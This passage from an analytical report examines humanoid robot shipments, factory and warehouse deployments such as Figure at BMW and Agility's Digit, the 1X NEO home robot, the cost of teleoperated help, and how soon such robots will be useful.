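| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 |

One cause of disagreement is the definition of a humanoid. In Counterpoint's count, the Chinese company AGIBOT came first with about 9,700 robots and its rival Unitree second with just over 7,000. AGIBOT's total includes robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, which Unitree argues aren't humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

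Counterpoint expects makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). IDC puts China's share of the market at 95%, so the two forecasts are close. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks too high, because to reach it makers would have to ship roughly three times as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first.

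A shipped robot still has to be installed at a customer's site, and it is productive only once it does work that the customer would otherwise pay for. Most humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were not meant for factories. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and the production of training data, and 19% to guiding people in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots together. If factories kept up their 2025 pace, they installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period.

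UBTECH, which makes the Walker S2 factory humanoid, shipped about 970 robots, or 4.4% of Counterpoint's total. This figure does not measure how many hours the robots worked, what they produced or how much help they needed.

### What humanoids have done at work

The best-documented factory job is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month project there with Figure 02, Figure's second humanoid robot. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them within 5 mm of their target position on a fixture. Conventional industrial robots then welded the parts. Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW Group reports the same numbers.

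Each cycle involved three parts, so the robot completed about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds on average. BMW's line required a cycle of 84 seconds. The robot would have loaded about 160,000 parts if it had worked at that pace without pause. It may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, so the difference doesn't prove that it was too slow. volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* puts the output at just under 72 parts an hour and notes that carmakers almost never publish a comparable figure for people. It concludes that the project shows the robot's endurance rather than its speed.

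Figure also doesn't report how often people helped the robot. It gives only its targets, which were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to have no interventions during a shift. The second target is much harder to meet than the first. At 240 cycles per shift, a 99% success rate leaves two or three bad loads, and a person has to deal with any that the robot can't correct. To get through 90% of shifts without a bad load, the robot would need to succeed in about 99.96% of cycles.

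BMW also had to adapt the workplace, including by adding barriers and improving the 5G connection (The Next Web, 2026). The most common hardware failure was in the robot's forearm, where Figure had packed motors, electronics and moving cables into a small space. The company redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

That model, Figure 03, came to Spartanburg in 2026 for a harder job. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to place them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The robot also pulls the heavy trolley. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a "first demonstration". Neither announcement gives the number of robots, their output or the number of interventions.

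Agility Robotics, an American company, has more experience with paying customers. Its humanoid, Digit, moves plastic crates called totes in warehouses and factories. The company's filing with American regulators reports more than 65,000 working hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That equals about 16 robots working two shifts a day, five days a week, for a year. *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes at one Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO.

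Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. The company plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month. At that price, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year. One customer has committed to more than $300 million of Digit 5 robots, which would pay for roughly 560 of them over five years. But the order is subject to contractual conditions, and Digit 5 will not be available until 2027.

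GXO has also signed an agreement with Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo. GXO might deploy at most 1,000 of the robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The two companies will first run trials of picking, packing and sorting in 2027. If Apollo meets agreed standards for productivity and safety, the first deployment will follow in North America late that year.

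European carmakers have similar plans. Renault intends to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, volny.centrum.cz reports, although it considers human dexterity and quick judgment irreplaceable. The 350 humanoids would be a small addition to the 11,000 conventional robots the company already has.

### Companies that use Physical Intelligence's models

Some companies that use learned models don't use humanoid robots. Physical Intelligence lists about 20 businesses that use its models, in fields including food preparation, farming, dairy work and packing. One of them, Actor, automates heavy machinery. At a commercial site in Utah, its wheel loader scoops up material and tips it into a lorry with no operator in the cab. A person may still be helping remotely, and the announcement gives no figures for interventions.

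Another company, Almond, builds a two-armed robot called Axol and wants it to eventually build itself. In a video, the robot removes rough edges from small spacers used in its own assembly. Almond's engineers got this working after four days of collecting data, training and testing. A job like this would once have required a specialised machine or a long programming project. How long Axol can work unattended is unknown. Most of the models run on remote servers, and some customers had trouble with their network connections.

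### A robot for the home

The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and buyers reserve one with a $200 deposit (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). NEO is 168 cm tall. Because it weighs only 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit, it should do less damage if it bumps into someone or falls.

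In April 2026, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a new factory in California that can build 10,000 robots a year. The company also reported selling its entire first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of opening orders in October 2025, but these sales were orders placed with a $200 deposit, 1% of the purchase price. In April, the robots were going to 1X's laboratory and its own home tests. The company planned its first customer deliveries for 2026, but there was no public report of one by early December. Customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027.

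1X expects the first NEOs to do only basic chores alone. For anything unfamiliar, the owner can book a session in "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot using a virtual reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes the safeguards. The expert can't connect until the owner lets them in, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. The software blurs people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms as off limits. But the expert can still see letters on a table, and the robot can't clean rooms that are off limits.

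NEO did poorly in an early press trial even though a person was controlling it. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Since a human was already making the decisions, much of the trouble must have come from the robot's hands, its balance and the operator's limited sense of what it was touching. Better autonomous software wouldn't have fixed all of this.

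### Remote operators as helpers and teachers

Teleoperation lets a company sell a robot before the robot can work alone. When the robot's control policy fails at a task, such as folding a shirt or filling a crate, a remote operator finishes it. The company then uses the recording of that session to train the next version of the policy.

Recordings of failures are especially useful. A policy trained only on good demonstrations learns what to do when everything is going well. After a small mistake, it is in a situation the demonstrators never encountered, so its next action is likely to be worse. An operator who takes over at that point shows how to recover from the mistakes this policy makes, which more flawless demonstrations would rarely show.

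The Swiss company Embodied AI has built its business around this cycle. A person steers its wheeled robot, AIR, from the first shift, so it is useful immediately. In its launch announcement, the company says the robot can typically do the job itself within a month, with the operator still available for anything new (Embodied AI, 2026). AIR is still in tests with manufacturers. An earlier two-armed system from the company reached 98% reliability at handling cables, against a customer's target of 90%.

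A month of steering is a lot of training for one job, though other methods sometimes need at least as much. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, one of Holson's household challenges, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). A factory robot must be far more reliable than one in a demo, so it could plausibly need the extra weeks of training.

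### What the help costs

Suppose one operator watches k robots, and each robot needs m minutes of help for every hour it works. The operator is fully occupied when

k × m = 60

A robot that needs constant steering takes up all 60 minutes of an operator's hour, so each one needs its own operator. If each robot needs only 6 minutes of help an hour, one person can in principle look after ten robots, and at 1.5 minutes, 40. Waymo has 43 cars per remote helper, which leaves at most 1.4 minutes an hour for each car.

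In practice, the operator should watch fewer robots than this, because several may need help at once. If each robot needs 1.5 minutes of help an hour, in random requests that average two minutes each, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about a minute and a half with 20 robots, four minutes with 32, and more than eight minutes with 40. Such waits are acceptable for a robot sorting parts but not for one holding a pan over a hot stove, which may be one reason 1X has blocked NEO from cooking at first.

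The cost of help can be compared with the cost of the robot. At $8,500 a month, Digit 5 costs $102,000 a year. If it works two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, the rent comes to $25.50 an hour. Suppose an operator and an ordinary warehouse worker each cost an employer $30 an hour. The total cost of an hour of the robot's work is then

$25.50 + $30 × m/60

| Help per hour | Robots per operator | Cost of help per robot-hour | Total per robot-hour |
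|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 | $30.00 | $55.50 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | $7.50 | $33.00 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | $3.00 | $28.50 |
| 1.5 minutes | 40 | $0.75 | $26.25 |

A robot that works as fast as a person costs less than the person if it needs less than nine minutes of help an hour, so it doesn't have to be fully autonomous. Reducing the help from six minutes an hour to 1.5 saves only another $2.25 an hour.

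Speed matters more. If the robot works at half a person's pace, it needs two hours to do an hour of the person's work, which costs $51 in rent alone. A robot that worked 7,000 hours a year, about 20 hours a day, would cost $14.57 an hour in rent, or $29.14 for the same work. That would be only slightly cheaper than the worker, and only if the robot needed almost no help. These figures also exclude the $25,000 that Agility charges to set up each robot and the cost of any changes to the building. Understanding AI notes that the price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it.

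A home robot can rely on much less human help. If 1X's experts also cost $30 an hour, a subscriber's $499 a month would pay for about 16.5 hours, or 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. NEO therefore has to learn most chores fairly quickly, or 1X will lose money on the customers who use it most.

### How soon humanoids will be useful

After the BMW project, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said humanoids were "no longer lab experiments". The makers expect rapid growth. 1X wants to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Agility plans to deploy about 800 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Bank of America forecasts that annual shipments of all humanoids will reach 1.2 million by 2030.

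Humanoid makers' best argument for legs and arms is that most workplaces suit the human body. Many car factories have aisles, shelves and workstations built for people, and rebuilding them around conventional robots can cost more than the robots. In theory, a humanoid could take over a job without any rebuilding. But the robot at BMW needed barriers, and Agility keeps its working Digit robots in enclosures away from people.

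The enclosures are necessary because a walking robot has to balance actively and falls if its motors stop. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, described one such failure to Understanding AI. Robots that had worked for a while began falling when they crouched, then worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with every step until crouching could disconnect a cable. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short demonstration would not have revealed it.

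Cheaper robots, at least, can also overheat. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in July that Unitree's G1 could work for five to 15 minutes before it needed ten minutes to cool down, which means it would work between a third and 60% of the time. Digit's 65,000 hours and Figure 02's ten-hour shifts show that better robots can last much longer, but they cost far more than a G1.

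Many roboticists therefore expect simpler machines to do much of the work. A wheeled robot doesn't fall when it loses power. An arm bolted to the floor can run on wall power and is easier to repair. Embodied AI chose wheels because factory floors are flat, and many of the robots in AGIBOT's total also have wheels. Legs are most clearly useful on stairs and rough ground, but few warehouses have either between the shelves and the loading dock.

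More broadly, sceptics argue that humanoids are not yet flexible enough. Companies have already automated most jobs that are worth programming one at a time, so humanoids need to be good at jobs that vary, but each deployment still takes a lot of preparation. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot work in a pharmacy warehouse. It took about 40 seconds to put each box in a chute, and Galbot had to train it for every new product. The company replied that the training took only five minutes and that its newer robots were twice as fast.

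Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology used in a deployed robot within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. He argued that it takes that long to learn how a method fails and to make failure unlikely when the robot works alone.

Parts of this case are already out of date. The newsletter noted that nobody had announced a solution to any of the harder challenges Holson set in January 2026, which included making a bed. In September, Figure's robots made beds in unfamiliar homes about two-thirds of the time. AMP1, controlled by a general-purpose model, handled objects it had not been trained on, so the five minutes of training per product may soon be unnecessary. In August, the start-up Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration.

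But these advances help the simpler machines that sceptics favour as much as they help humanoids. AMP1 used an ordinary arm fixed to a table. If a general-purpose model can control that arm well, a warehouse has less reason to pay for a robot with legs. Humanoids will probably do best where a job involves stairs, or where one robot has to do many jobs in a building that nobody wants to alter. Homes fit that description better than warehouses, but robots are least reliable in homes and cannot be kept in enclosures there.

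The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins compare robot manipulation now to self-driving cars in 2015, when dozens of start-ups had impressive prototypes. That year, the head of Google's self-driving car project hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Waymo's public service opened five years later and took another six to reach its present size. On the same schedule, robots that can do a range of manual jobs would reach their first ordinary customers around 2031 and become common in some cities around 2037.

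Robots may be ready for simple jobs sooner than that schedule implies, because mistakes matter less there than on the road. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, and a remote operator can step in when it gets stuck. But no carmaker or warehouse company has yet published evidence that a humanoid earned back its cost.
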